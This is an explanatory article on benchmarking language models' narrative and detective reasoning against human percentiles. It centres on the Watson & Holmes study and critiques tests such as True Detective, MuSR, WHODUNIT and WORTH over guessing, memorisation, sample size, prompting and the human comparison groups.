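# Measuring language models' progress on narrative reasoning against human percentiles

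## What is being measured, and the terms needed

Narrative-reasoning tests measure how well a person or a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can work out what a story leaves unsaid. Researchers can give the same test to people and to successive models, then express each model's score as a rank among the people. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) did this at University College London (UCL) with a detective board game. They found that the models rose from the lower quartile of the human group to roughly its top 5% over nine months of 2025. They attributed about half of the rise to steady improvement from one release to the next, and the other half to a jump that came with reasoning models, a new kind of model.

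That result depends on several assumptions and choices. Solving the game has to require reasoning from a story rather than, say, recalling a solution from training. People and models have to face the same cases under the same conditions, and their answers have to be marked the same way. "Top 5%" refers to a wider population, whose spread of scores Leelawat and Griffin estimated from five undergraduates. The nine-month figure depends on which models are plotted and which day counts as each model's release. In their conclusion, Leelawat and Griffin write "top 14%" instead of "top 5%", because their best estimate puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at the 98th percentile but their 95% confidence interval extends down to the 86th.

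### Reasoning from a story

*NarraBench* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) defines a narrative, at minimum, as someone telling someone else that somebody did something, somewhere, at some time and for some reason. The teller can leave much of this implicit, so the reader has to supply it. Narrative reasoning is the part of that work that involves drawing conclusions the text supports but does not state.

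*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses two existing tests that show the idea on a small scale. CosmosQA takes stories from personal blogs and asks about causes, effects and facts that the blogger never mentions. XStoryCloze asks for the coherent ending to a four-sentence story. The same paper adds a control, OpenBookQA, whose school science questions also take several steps of reasoning but have no characters or sequence of events to track, so they can be hard without being narrative.

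Narrative reasoning is also narrower than understanding a story. Hamilton and colleagues list fifty tasks under narrative understanding, including recognising genre, point of view and the build-up of suspense. Detective questions mostly concern causes and motives, which their taxonomy classes as matters on which readers can reasonably differ. Answers about a detective story can still be marked because its author has settled on one solution in advance. A detective test therefore measures how well someone reaches the author's intended answer, which is a somewhat specialised skill.

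### Deduction, induction and abduction

Here is an invented case. Mrs Harrow, a widow with two lodgers, winds her late husband's gold watch at three in the afternoon and locks it in her desk. At seven the watch is gone. The lock has no scratches. The spare key hangs on its usual nail in the kitchen, with coal dust on it. Pike, one of the lodgers, left on the two o'clock train and does not return until the next morning. Dunn, the other, has come home penniless from each of the last four race days, and there was racing yesterday. This afternoon, for the first time in a year, he offered to bring in the coal. Who took the watch, and how?

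Most readers will answer that Dunn took it with the spare key, although the story never states this. They reach that answer by combining three kinds of inference.

Deduction derives what must be true if the premises are true. The watch was in the desk at three, so the thief took it after three. Pike was away from two o'clock until the next morning. Therefore Pike did not take it. If those facts are true, no further clue can overturn the conclusion.

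Induction generalises from repeated observations. For example, four race days have left Dunn with empty pockets, so yesterday's races probably did too, although he may have backed a winner.

Abduction is reasoning to the best available explanation. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, starts from the logical form that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave it in the nineteenth century. In that form, we observe a surprising fact. If some hypothesis were true, we would expect that fact, so we have reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. For example, coal dust on a key is surprising. If Dunn slipped the key off its nail while carrying coal, we would expect the dust, and this would also explain the unmarked lock and his sudden helpfulness. This gives us reason to suspect Dunn but doesn't prove his guilt, because Mrs Harrow may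 have handled the key herself after seeing to the fire and then put the watch somewhere else.

Salimi and colleagues split abduction into two stages, producing candidate explanations and choosing among them. A question that lists four suspects tests only the second stage, while "Who took the watch, and how?" tests both.

The border between induction and abduction is much less clear than the border around deduction. Induction and abduction both go beyond what the premises contain, and a new fact can overturn either. Some philosophers classify abduction as a kind of induction. Gilbert Harman argued roughly the reverse in 1965, treating generalisation as a special case of inference to the best explanation. The dispute has lasted because the same conclusion can be both, as "he loses at the races" is both a generalisation about Dunn and an explanation of his empty pockets.

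The Watson & Holmes data have the same problem. Leelawat and Griffin had a version of GPT-5 rate how much each question depended on each kind of inference, on a five-level scale scored from 0 to 4. Abduction averaged 3.1, deduction 2.4 and induction 1.1. When the model was given only the opening of each case, abduction averaged 2.9 but deduction fell to 1.0. This makes sense, because a reader who has not yet heard about Pike's train can guess at a thief but cannot rule anyone out. Still, the rater was a language model, and the two researchers concede that most of the questions mix the three kinds and are very hard to rate. They also cite the many commentators who have noticed that Sherlock Holmes's "deductions" are often abductions. It seems safest to treat narrative reasoning as one mixed skill, with abduction as its main component, and to put little weight on scores broken down by type.

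### Models, releases and benchmarks

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. It produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A release is when a developer makes a particular model available under a name, which gives researchers a specific model to test and a date to plot its results against. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are separate releases. Leelawat and Griffin list 22 models, dating from September 2023 to August 2025.

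Hamilton and colleagues define a benchmark as an annotated dataset or a testing technique for measuring how accurately language models do a task. They add that it should run on any developer's model and allow comparison between models. Comparing models over time also requires the questions and the marking to stay the same from the first release to the last.

### Completion models and reasoning models

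A completion model answers directly, without a long trained reasoning phase. A reasoning model has had further training, largely by reinforcement learning (training by reward), to work through a problem at length before it answers.

Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* explains where the difference comes from. Developers used to improve models mainly by pre-training them on a huge and varied body of text, then post-training them to be useful to people. In principle, a model could also improve by using more computation on each answer. Users could try this by asking a model to think step by step, but with models like the original GPT-4, the gains from longer reasoning shrank quickly. Reinforcement learning changed that. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the term inference-time scaling for improving a model's performance with more computation while it generates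 an answer, and writes that models trained to reason at length do this remarkably well.

The best-documented case is in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese company, took the base version of its existing model V3 and trained it on mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. It rewarded correct final answers and a layout that separated the reasoning from the answer, but did not constrain the reasoning itself. During training, accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses grew steadily longer. Late in the run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and performance jumped.

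In the Watson & Holmes abstract, Leelawat and Griffin associate the step in scores with "reasoning-oriented model architectures". Strictly, though, an architecture is the design of the network, meaning its layers and how they connect. DeepSeek-R1 has the same architecture as V3, as Raschka notes in a comparison of open models' designs, which also finds the models of 2024 and 2025 structurally very similar to GPT-2 from 2019. R1 differs from V3 in its training and in the amount of computation behind each answer. OpenAI and Google have published much less about how they built the models that lead on Watson & Holmes, so extending the point to them is an inference, though probably a safe one. The distinction affects how to read the trend, because a new architecture suggests a single switch from old to new, whereas developers can keep adding training and computation gradually.

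Models are also easy to put in the wrong class. Leelawat and Griffin list DeepSeek V3 as a reasoning model, although DeepSeek made its reasoning model by training V3 further.

By late 2026, whether a model reasons depends partly on its settings and no longer only on the model. OpenAI lets developers choose a reasoning effort for each request, on a scale from none to max, though the available levels vary by model. According to documentation from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Sol accepts "none" but GPT-6 Astra always reasons. Anthropic keeps thinking always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and offers an effort setting for its depth. *Adaptive thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that Claude models may skip thinking on simple problems at lower effort levels. Reports of 2026 scores therefore need to give the effort setting along with the model's name.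 On Watson & Holmes, the higher settings made almost no difference. GPT-5 scored 2.10 overall at its ordinary setting and 2.11 at high effort, on a scale from 0 to 3 that credits early answers as well as complete ones.

### Ranking against people

A percentile is the percentage of a group that scores below a given score. Suppose a model scores 21 out of 30 on a test. If 20 people take the same test and 17 of them score below 21, the model is at the 85th percentile (17 divided by 20). If the 20 people are instead retired police detectives and only 9 of them score below 21, the same answers put the model at the 45th percentile.

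The comparison group is the set of people whose scores a model is ranked against, and a percentile is meaningless without one. For Watson & Holmes, the group was five computer science students at UCL, whom Leelawat and Griffin recruited with an advertisement that mentioned solving detective cases. The share of five people who scored below the model can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. A figure like 98 therefore depends on an assumption about how scores are distributed in the wider population that the five represent, and Leelawat and Griffin assumed a normal distribution (a bell curve). In such a case, the percentile is the share of that population *estimated* to score below the model.

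The alternative is to score against a fixed standard, as a driving test does. In the invented example, 21 marks out of 30 is 70%, whoever else takes the test. The two methods can give quite different impressions of the same performance. GPT-5 beat all five students on overall score, but its average at the end of a case, when it had every clue, was 2.41. A 3 means that every element of the answer is present and correct, so GPT-5 was still leaving things out or getting them wrong.

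Equal differences in score can also become unequal differences in percentile. GPT-4.1 scored 1.45 overall, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.80 and OpenAI's o3-pro 2.14, and Leelawat and Griffin place them at the 53rd, 88th and 99th percentiles. The two gaps in score are almost identical (0.35 and 0.34), but the lower one spans 35 percentile points and the upper one 11. Scores are therefore the better first guide to how fast models are improving. Percentiles better convey what a score means in human terms, provided the reader knows which humans the models are being compared with.

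### The order of the work

The researcher first chooses a narrative test and gives it to people and models on equal terms. They then grade the answers, which are usually free text, and convert each score into a percentile of the comparison group. Next, they choose which model releases to plot, date them, and separate the steady gain from any sudden jump. It is worth asking what a high percentile shows about a model, and whether the trend can support a forecast, only after these steps.

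## Choosing a narrative test

To rank this month's models against one another, a researcher only needs a test on which better models score higher. A trend against people needs more. Leelawat and Griffin list what an ideal reasoning benchmark would have: immunity to leaks of test material into training data, a precise score, a robust human baseline, resistance to saturation (models reaching the maximum) and naturalistic content. They conclude that nobody has fully achieved this yet. For detective tests, the list comes down to five practical requirements:

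- The models have not seen the stories. A model that remembers the ending does not need the clues. Newer models also train on newer copies of the web, so a story that leaks after the first round of testing can raise later scores and look like progress.
- Guessing earns little.
- People have taken the same test, the researchers describe who they were, and each person has a score. An average is enough to say that a model beats the typical person, but not to give it a percentile.
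- There are enough questions to tell successive releases apart.
- The best current model still has room to improve.

The stories also have to be solvable, because even a perfect reasoner can only guess if the text lacks clues to the culprit. Detective writers call this fair play. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2026) defines it formally using two imaginary readers. A "gullible reader" follows the most obvious clues, while a "brilliant reader" makes the best possible use of every clue in the text. In a fair story, the clues mislead the gullible reader but steadily raise the probability that the brilliant reader assigns to the true culprit. The paper's main example is Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, in which the narrator is the murderer. He faked his alibi with a dictaphone, and his own account mentions a moved chair that points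 to where he hid it.

Real readers also use information that no detective has. They know how many pages remain, what twists an author likes and what sort of character tends to be guilty. Language models have probably read far more detective fiction than any human participant, so some of their score may come from knowing the genre. No test discussed here separates that knowledge from reasoning.

### Puzzles with a list of suspects

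*True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2023) uses 191 puzzles from 5 Minute Mystery, a website where authors post short detective stories and readers choose the answer from a list. The stories average about 1,200 words. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 27 tests of abduction, includes two model answers to one of these puzzles, in which someone has stolen an autographed second base from a display case. According to the answers, the accounts of two of the four suspects place the base in the case before Mary Thornton came back with the principal's keys, a third suspect had no stated opportunity, and Mary was wearing an oversized sweater. Both answers correctly name Mary, but a solver could reach that answer by ruling out the other three suspects, without noticing the sweater or working out how she removed the base.

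The main weakness of multiple choice is that a model can guess the right answer. A random pick is right 25% of the time with four suspects and 20% with five. True Detective has 160 puzzles with four options, 30 with five and one with three, so random guessing would get about 46 of the 191 right on average, or 24%.

Ruling out even one or two suspects makes a correct guess much more likely. With four suspects, clearing one raises the chance from 25% to 33%, and clearing two raises it to 50%. With five suspects, the same steps give 25% and 33%. A solver who cleared two innocent suspects in every True Detective puzzle and then picked at random from the rest would have an expected score of 80 + 10 + 1 = 91 out of 191, or 47.6%. The human average is 47%. People may well not be solving the puzzles this way, but their average is no higher than this mix of elimination and guessing would produce.

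A common correction for guessing subtracts the guessing rate from the score and divides the result by one minus the guessing rate. For True Detective, this turns the human average of 47% into 30%. GPT-4, the best model that Del and Fishel tested, scored 38% when told to reason step by step, which becomes 18%. The correction helps compare tests with different numbers of options, but it assumes that solvers either know the answer or pick blindly, so it still gives too much credit to someone who eliminates suspects before guessing. When GPT-4 had to answer immediately, it scored 27%, which is indistinguishable from guessing because chance alone would move a random guesser's score by about 3 points in either direction.

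The problem is worse in the murder mysteries of MuSR, a set of 250 short stories with two suspects each, where guessing scores 50% on average. *ABACUS* (2026) describes one in which Murray was poisoned with bleach, and both Gloria and Chris had access to it. Murray had leaked Gloria's choreography to a rival troupe. The only other clue about Chris, a coach, is a three-year-old report that a player accidentally swallowed cleaning fluid. The official answer is Gloria, but Kimi, a Chinese model, chose Chris because it inferred a possible blackmail motive from the old report, though nothing in the text supports this.

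ABACUS gets this right by having a model judge each suspect's means, opportunity and motive separately. Strong support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0, each weighted by the probability the model gives it. Gloria's total is 2.37 and Chris's is 1.55, and motive accounts for about 82% of the gap. So solving the case mostly depends on noticing which suspect has a stated reason to kill. This is a fair thing to test, but much of it can be done with a checklist.

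DetectBench is much larger, with about 4,000 multiple-choice questions. The stories in its basic version average only 140 words, and two harder versions use longer texts. People scored 74%, while the best model, GPT-4 with a specially written prompt, scored 62%. DetectBench also scores separately whether a model found the relevant evidence, and it reports cases in which a model did so but still answered wrongly.

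Writing an answer is harder than choosing one. In *AbductionBench*, the average score on a set of everyday two-sentence stories fell from 84.5% when models chose between explanations to 38.2% when they had to write one. On a second set, about causes, it fell from 82.8% to 47.5%. Some of this gap comes from marking, because a language model compared each written explanation with a single reference answer and may have rejected reasonable alternatives. Some also comes from guessing, which gives a 50% score when there are two options, but guessing alone can't explain a gap this large. Letting models choose more than one explanation from the list also made the task harder, lowering their scores by 10.6 points on average.

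### What newer models score

GPT-4's 38% on True Detective and 62% on DetectBench are now only of historical interest. In their survey, Salimi and colleagues ran newer models on all 191 True Detective puzzles and all 250 MuSR murders:

| | True Detective | MuSR murders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind guessing | 24% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 3B (a very small model) | 21.9% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 68.0% |
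| GPT-5.4 | 42.9% | 60.8% |
| People, on average | 47.0% | 92.1% |

The survey's narrative reasoning scores barely improved between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and fell on MuSR, but they probably understate GPT-5.4 badly. The prompts told models to reply with only the number of the chosen option, and GPT-5.4 is much better when it can work through a problem first. The 7-point drop on MuSR could also be chance, since the standard error of the difference between two scores on 250 stories is about 4 points.

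On inputs longer than 2,000 tokens in *AbductionBench*, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 27.5% when it answered directly and 85.8% in answers with three or four steps of written reasoning. This gap overstates the benefit of reasoning because models tend to write more steps on harder cases, and the model's eight-step answers scored only 33.3%. Still, the gap is so large that it is hard to treat answer-only scores as a measure of what a model can do.

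The same paper, from November 2026, reports the highest True Detective score of the three studies, 73.3%, by the best of the eight models it tested. After correcting for guessing, that model scores about 65% and the average visitor to the website 30%. The top ten human solvers on the site score 80–90%, so the best model is much closer to them than to the average visitor. The eight models included GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash but no Claude model or GPT-6, so the best current score is probably higher.

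GPT-4's 38%, GPT-5.4's 42.9% and this 73.3% do not show that progress suddenly accelerated in 2026, because the three studies used different instructions and the 73.3% comes from a sample of 50 puzzles. Salimi and colleagues ran each puzzle three times, which reduces the randomness in a model's answers but does not make up for the small sample. The 95% margin is about 12 points either way, so the model's score on the full set could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 86%. Measuring a trend on True Detective requires rerunning the old models alongside the new ones.

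Using different prompts for different models can also create a misleading trend. Lee, Kang and Shin (2026), in *Make LLMs See Like Investigators, Not Just Think More*, tested ten models on the MuSR murder mysteries with a method borrowed from criminal investigators, who set out competing hypotheses and weigh the evidence against each. The method beat general-purpose prompting strategies on every model. If a researcher gave newer models this prompt and older ones a plain question, the chart would combine progress in models with progress in prompting. GPT-4 already had this kind of help from its prompt when it scored 62% on DetectBench.

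### Stories the models may remember

Published detective fiction is cheap and plentiful, and much of it is good, but its solutions are also public. *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) uses novels and short stories from Project Gutenberg, a free library of books whose copyright has expired, and takes the answers for most of them from study guides such as CliffsNotes. The model reads the story and names the culprit without a list to choose from. GPT-4-turbo scored 83.5% and GPT-4o 82.7% (Leelawat and Griffin give 84% for GPT-4o). The study has no human comparison group.

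Gupta acknowledges that the culprit's identity is "probably already in model's memory" and tried to check how much this matters by changing the characters' names. One version of each story swapped all the names, and others used names from Harry Potter, Hollywood or Bollywood. Accuracy fell noticeably with every name swapped and was higher with the famous names. In the paper's abstract, however, widely recognised names lower accuracy the most. Leelawat and Griffin put the overall drop at 1 to 3 points.

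The drop could be this small even if the models were mostly remembering the stories rather than reasoning about them. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", which is in the dataset, a racehorse disappears from a stable on Dartmoor and its trainer lies dead on the moor. Changing the trainer's name to Draco Malfoy leaves the horse, the moor and the plot the same. A model that recognises the story and remembers that the trainer was the villain only has to find his new name. More than half of the titles in *WHODUNIT* are Sherlock Holmes stories, which must be among the easiest to recognise. In *Characterizing the Investigative Methods of Fictional Detectives with Large Language Models* (2025), models given only a profile of a famous detective's investigative traits named the right detective in 96 of 105 cases.

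The drop also may not come from memorization. Swapping names throughout a novel can leave a confusing text, which would lower the score of even a model with no memory of the book. Gupta's list has about eighty titles, so a drop of 1 to 3 points amounts to one or two stories.

A more basic problem is that WHODUNIT may include the solutions. *WORTH Benchmark* (Zou and Xu, 2026), a pilot of a new detective test, describes WHODUNIT as giving models the full text, and Gupta does not mention removing the endings. If the final chapters stay in, the detective explains the solution, and a model needs neither memory nor reasoning to find it. In that case, the 83% score measures reading comprehension over a long text.

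Some of the stories are also poor tests of detection. In *Crime and Punishment*, the reader watches Raskolnikov commit the murder early in the novel. In "Silver Blaze", Holmes identifies the horse as the murderer of its trainer, John Straker, but the answer key lists Straker as the answer, so a model that answered "the horse" would get no marks.

DetectiveQA has 1,200 questions in Chinese and English about detective novels, with reference reasoning steps for scoring a model's intermediate work. It also uses published books, so the same worry about memory applies. The novels average over 100,000 tokens, which is about 75,000 English words or five hours of reading. Reading just ten would take each human participant about fifty hours, which may be why novel-length tests tend not to come with human scores.

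TurnaboutLLM uses cases from the video games *Ace Attorney* and *Danganronpa*. The model has to find the piece of evidence that contradicts a piece of testimony. Guessing rarely works, since ten statements and ten pieces of evidence make 100 possible pairs and a random pick succeeds 1% of the time. A program can still mark the answer. Early results hinted that longer reasoning helps less on this test than one might expect. The test has two drawbacks. It mainly measures whether a model can tell if two statements can both be true, which is closer to deduction than to abduction, and fans have posted complete solutions to both games online.

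Two other checks would be more informative than changing names. The simpler one is to give the model only the title and the question. If it names the culprit, it has seen the story. However, a model that fails this check might still remember the ending once it starts reading. The stronger one is to rewrite the key evidence so that someone else is guilty, then see whether the model's answer changes. A model that still names the original culprit is relying on memory, or at least not on the clues. Zou and Xu plan a test like this but have not yet run it.

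### Stories written for the test

The surest way to avoid memorised solutions is to write new stories. For WORTH, Zou and Xu use original Chinese mysteries by professional authors, who choose the key clue sentences before writing the story. The pilot has two episodes, of 120 and 134 sentences. A model must choose a limited number of sentences as evidence and then say which characters took part in the murder, without knowing how many did.

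One example shows how the authors hide clues. After a fight, a character limps on his left leg and walks with a crutch under his left arm. Someone with a real injury would normally hold the crutch on the other side. He is faking, but the fight seems to explain the crutch, so readers don't question it.

Guessing is nearly useless here. The second episode has nine candidates, three of them guilty, so someone who tossed a coin for each would have a 1 in 512 chance of picking exactly the right set. Each correct name earns 2 points, while the most misleading wrong name loses 8 points.

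Zou and Xu ran eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3, five times each on the second episode. Of the 37 runs they could score, 31 chose the same set of wrong characters. In one place, a sentence that casts suspicion on a character is next to one that helps to clear them. The models chose the first sentence 25 times and never chose the second.

This may show a real weakness in how models weigh evidence, or a flaw in the story. If most careful human readers chose the same wrong characters, the episode would fail the fair-play standard, and the models' answer would be reasonable. Human scores could settle this. Thousands of people have played each episode as an online game, but Zou and Xu have not yet processed those records.

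Newly written stories also don't stay new after release. Zou and Xu tested models on the first episode the day it came out, and on the second nine or more days after release. They say they cannot rule out earlier exposure, though it seems unlikely to have mattered much, given how badly the models did on the second episode. But models trained on text from after August 2026 may well have seen both stories, along with players' discussion of the answers. The stories need to stay private to measure a trend over several years.

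### How many questions, and which people

A test with more questions can detect smaller improvements. When two models score around 50% on True Detective's 191 puzzles, the gap between them has to be about 10 points before it clearly exceeds chance. Detecting a 5-point gap reliably takes about 770 puzzles. These figures treat the two models' results as independent. Giving both models the same puzzles usually makes somewhat smaller gaps detectable, because models tend to miss the same ones. Successive releases often differ by less than 10 points, so True Detective can show the overall direction over several releases but often not the difference between one release and the next.

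Repeated runs on one story cannot replace more stories. In WORTH, 31 of the 37 scored runs on the second episode contained the same mistake, so as evidence of how well models solve mysteries, the 37 runs are closer to one observation than to 37.

True Detective's human baseline draws on almost 2,000 first attempts per puzzle, but nobody has described who made them. The website's guidelines ask for stories at a sixth- to eighth-grade reading level, and Del and Fishel mention that teachers can use them in class, so the 47% average may include a lot of twelve-year-olds. It may also include people who clicked on an answer without reading carefully. The website's statistics are averages for each puzzle, with no distribution of scores across people. A model that scores 60% is therefore above the average attempt and below the top ten solvers, but its position can't be determined more precisely from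 the published figures.

DetectBench did recruit participants. Each answered 15 questions from a pool of 250, and three people answered each question, which implies 50 participants, ten times as many as in Watson & Holmes. But 15 questions give a very rough score for any one person. Someone who would get 74% right in the long run will often score 60% or 87% by luck. This widens the apparent spread between people and makes a high-scoring model look less exceptional than it is.

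### Judging the tests

| Test | Material | Answer | Human scores | Highest model score cited here | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True Detective | 191 puzzles of about 1,200 words | One of 3–5 options | 47% average, top ten 80–90% | 73.3% (2026, 50 puzzles) | Solutions online, undescribed solvers |
| DetectBench | About 4,000 questions, most basic stories very short | Multiple choice | 74%, about 50 people | 62% (GPT-4) | Old model scores, rough individual scores |
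| MuSR murders | 250 short stories | One of two suspects | 92.1% | 68.0% (GPT-4o, answer only) | 50% by guessing |
| WHODUNIT | About 80 novels and stories | Culprit's name | None | 83.5% (GPT-4-turbo) | Famous stories, endings possibly included |
| DetectiveQA | 1,200 questions on whole novels | Answers with reasoning steps | None cited here | None cited here | Published novels, hours of reading |
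| TurnaboutLLM | Cases from two video game series | A contradicting pair | None cited here | None cited here | Solutions online, mostly deduction |
| WORTH pilot | Two original stories | Clue sentences and any number of characters | Collected but not reported | Most runs wrong on the second story | Only two stories |

None of these tests can support a trend in human percentiles as it stands. True Detective is probably the most useful as a cheap second check, if the researcher runs every model on all 191 puzzles with the same instructions and lets each one reason before it answers. It may not stay useful for long, since the best model already scores close to the top solvers. The MuSR murder mysteries appear to leave more room for improvement, but the scores of 68% and 60.8% came from answer-only prompts, so they are a poor guide to how much room remains.

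WORTH has the best design for measuring reasoning, because its stories are new and guessing does not improve scores. To track progress over time, it would need perhaps a few dozen more stories, kept offline, and scores from players whose backgrounds the researchers know. That would be expensive, because each story requires professional writers who also understand test design.

Leelawat and Griffin found a cheaper source of unfamiliar stories in a commercial board game whose publisher does not distribute the case texts online. They had players write out their answers instead of choosing from a list. The tradeoff was a small test, with 37 questions across 11 cases.

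## Giving people and models the same test

In the board game Watson & Holmes, three to seven players compete to be the first to solve a Sherlock Holmes mystery. They start with an introduction of about 600 words, such as an account of a new client visiting Holmes, and learn more by visiting locations, each with about 160 words of story on the back of a card. Players bid for locations with carriage tokens and must outbid anyone already at the location they want. A player who feels ready goes to 221B Baker Street, sees the case questions, writes down answers and compares them with the official ones. The player wins if all the answers are correct. Otherwise, the player tells the others only how many were right, and the rest carry on.

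In the tutorial case, "A damsel in distress", one question is how exactly John Bont died. He had foam around his mouth, which suggests a fast poison, and a puncture wound in his chest under a small red stain on his shirt. Someone had recently bought strychnine and a medical kit. Strychnine is too bitter to swallow without noticing, so someone probably injected him with it. A solver has to combine these clues, because no single statement reveals the answer.

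### What the researchers changed

Leelawat and Griffin wanted to test reasoning rather than strategy, so their version has one player, no tokens and no rivals, and the player can visit the locations in any order. They also dropped cases that rely on pictures or significant special rules, which left twelve. They used the first for practice and scored the other eleven, which average 2,900 words and 15 locations. Each scored case has two to five questions, for a total of 37.

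Two other changes affect the task more. The solver sees the questions at the start, and answers all of them after the introduction and again after every location until none are left to visit. Unlike the original, the adapted game doesn't test whether players can work out what matters without knowing the questions, or judge when they know enough to risk an answer. Answering repeatedly gives about 16 sets of answers per case instead of one, or roughly 590 answers from each solver, so the researchers can give credit for solving a case early.

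All solvers end a case with the same evidence, but they visit the locations in different orders, so a lucky order could raise a solver's early scores. This doesn't seem to have favoured the models much. The students' orders had an average correlation of 0.44 with one another. GPT-5's orders had a correlation of 0.52 with the students' and GPT-4.1's had 0.48, so the models chose locations much as the students did.

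### Five students, an hour a case

The five computer science undergraduates had to be at least 18 and have good English. Each solved every case in a separate video call with an experimenter. The student started with a slide deck containing the introduction, the questions and a list of locations. Whenever the student chose a location, the experimenter added its text to the deck. Students could go back to earlier slides, highlight text and take notes, and they entered their answers on a shared sheet.

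The median time per case was 59 minutes, and the middle half of the times fell between 48 and 71 minutes. Reading 2,900 words once takes about 12 minutes, so most of the hour was spent rereading, thinking and writing. Including the practice case, each student needed about twelve hours. Testing five students therefore took about 60 hours of an experimenter's time, which may explain the small sample.

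Leelawat and Griffin paid the students the London Living Wage for the time they spent, so nobody had a reason to rush, and doubled the pay of the highest scorer on each case. Other researchers often pay a base amount plus a bonus for performance. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a study of payment schemes in research on people making decisions with AI, cites one that paid $1 for taking part and up to $1 more for accurate forecasts. Under that scheme a small improvement can earn a little more, but under Leelawat and Griffin's it earns nothing extra unless the student comes first. The best student averaged 1.80 overall and the weakest 0.89, so the weakest may well have seen little chance of the bonus. Leelawat and Griffin acknowledge this problem and suggest that a more graded reward might have produced more consistent effort.

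### Did the students try hard enough?

Among the five students, those who took longer tended to score higher. Average time per case explained 60% of the variation in average score (R² = 0.60). Taking 75 minutes instead of 50 was associated with an overall score 0.60 points higher, a large difference given the average score of 1.43.

Leelawat and Griffin report that this link is significant at the 95% level, which looks too confident for five data points. On a standard correlation test, five people whose times and scores were unrelated would show a link at least this strong about one time in eight. Even if the link is real, it's unclear, as they point out, whether the extra time caused the higher scores or abler students chose to spend longer. Slower students may also have written fuller answers, which would raise their scores because the marking credits each correct element.

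If the extra time did cause the higher scores, the models' ranks depend heavily on how much effort the students made. Suppose every student had spent ten more minutes per case and gained 0.24 points, with the spread between students unchanged. Assuming normally distributed scores, as the two researchers do, GPT-4.1 would fall from the 53rd percentile to about the 24th, and GPT-5 from the 98th to about the 91st. GPT-5 would still rank high, but GPT-4.1 would no longer match the average person.

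Offering models money doesn't have the same effect. *Artificial Effort* (2026) compared prompts with and without a promise of payment, including some that told the model it was a human participant, and found no reliable difference in performance. The paper argues that a model always exerts the maximum effort its architecture allows. This seems too strong for reasoning models, many of which have an effort setting. Researchers can fix that setting, but a student's effort varies with pay, interest and mood.

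"Top 5%" therefore means the top 5% of students who volunteered to solve detective cases, practised once, and then worked for about an hour per case at an hourly wage. They are probably better at these puzzles than most adults, though the study tested nobody else. Leelawat and Griffin call the 95th percentile of this group "expert" performance, but "very good student" is more accurate, since none of the five needed any experience of detective work or the game.

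### How the models played

Each model played through a series of separate prompts. In the first, it received the introduction and the questions and gave its answers. In the next, it received a list of the locations it had not yet visited and picked the one it judged most informative. In a third kind of prompt, it answered the questions again with the text of the new location included. The second and third kinds alternated until the model had visited every location. A case with 15 locations takes about 31 prompts, and a full run takes about 340.

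Each prompt repeated the introduction and the text of all locations visited so far. Leelawat and Griffin deliberately left out the model's earlier answers, so at each new location the model had to work out again anything it had worked out before.

The researchers left temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, at the default of 1.0. Some models, such as OpenAI's o1, don't allow users to change it. They ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 five times each and averaged the scores, and ran the other models once.

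The standard prompt asked for concise answers "without explanations", which probably affects some models more than others. A reasoning model can still work through the case before answering, but a completion model that follows the instruction has almost no room to reason. The instruction could therefore make reasoning models look further ahead than they are.

Leelawat and Griffin partly tested this by trying two other prompts on their main models. The discussion prompt asked the model to discuss means, motive, opportunity and any unexplained evidence before answering. The revision prompt then showed the model its first attempt, presented as a previous solver's work, and asked it to criticise that attempt and answer again.

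| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | GPT-5's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 1.45 | 2.10 | 0.65 |
| Discussion | 1.60 | 2.02 | 0.42 |
| Revision | 1.50 | 2.18 | 0.68 |

They conclude that the choice of prompt made no reliable difference, because they consider score differences below 0.17 unlikely to be meaningful. But most of that 0.17 comes from having only 37 questions, and all three prompts used the same 37, so run-to-run variation, which has a standard deviation of 0.08, is a better basis for comparing them. If they ran the discussion prompt once, GPT-4.1's gain of 0.15 is about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but could still be chance. Running each prompt five times would be an easy way to find out, and it's worth doing because the discussion prompt cuts GPT-5's lead by about a third.

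The discussion prompt may also have been weaker than intended. The published version still includes an instruction to answer "without explanations" a few lines before the request for a discussion. A model could reasonably apply the first instruction only to the final answers, or it could keep the discussion short.

In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, recommends marking all models' answers in the same way but is more flexible about prompts. If the aim is to find out what a model can do, a prompt that suits it badly reveals little, so evaluators should tune prompts and document what they tried. They should tune on different questions from the ones they report, typically keeping 20–30% of the questions back for the final test. For Watson & Holmes, that would leave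 only 7 to 11 questions, too few to be useful. A researcher could instead tune on the practice case, and perhaps on text-only versions of the cases that the study left out.

### Where the conditions differed

| | Students | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story so far | Slides they could reread | Full text in every prompt |
| Earlier answers | On their answer sheet | Hidden |
| Notes and unfinished theories | Kept | Lost after each prompt |
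| Practice | One case | None |
| Incentive | Hourly wage, double for the winner | None |
| Attempts | One | Five for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, one for the rest |

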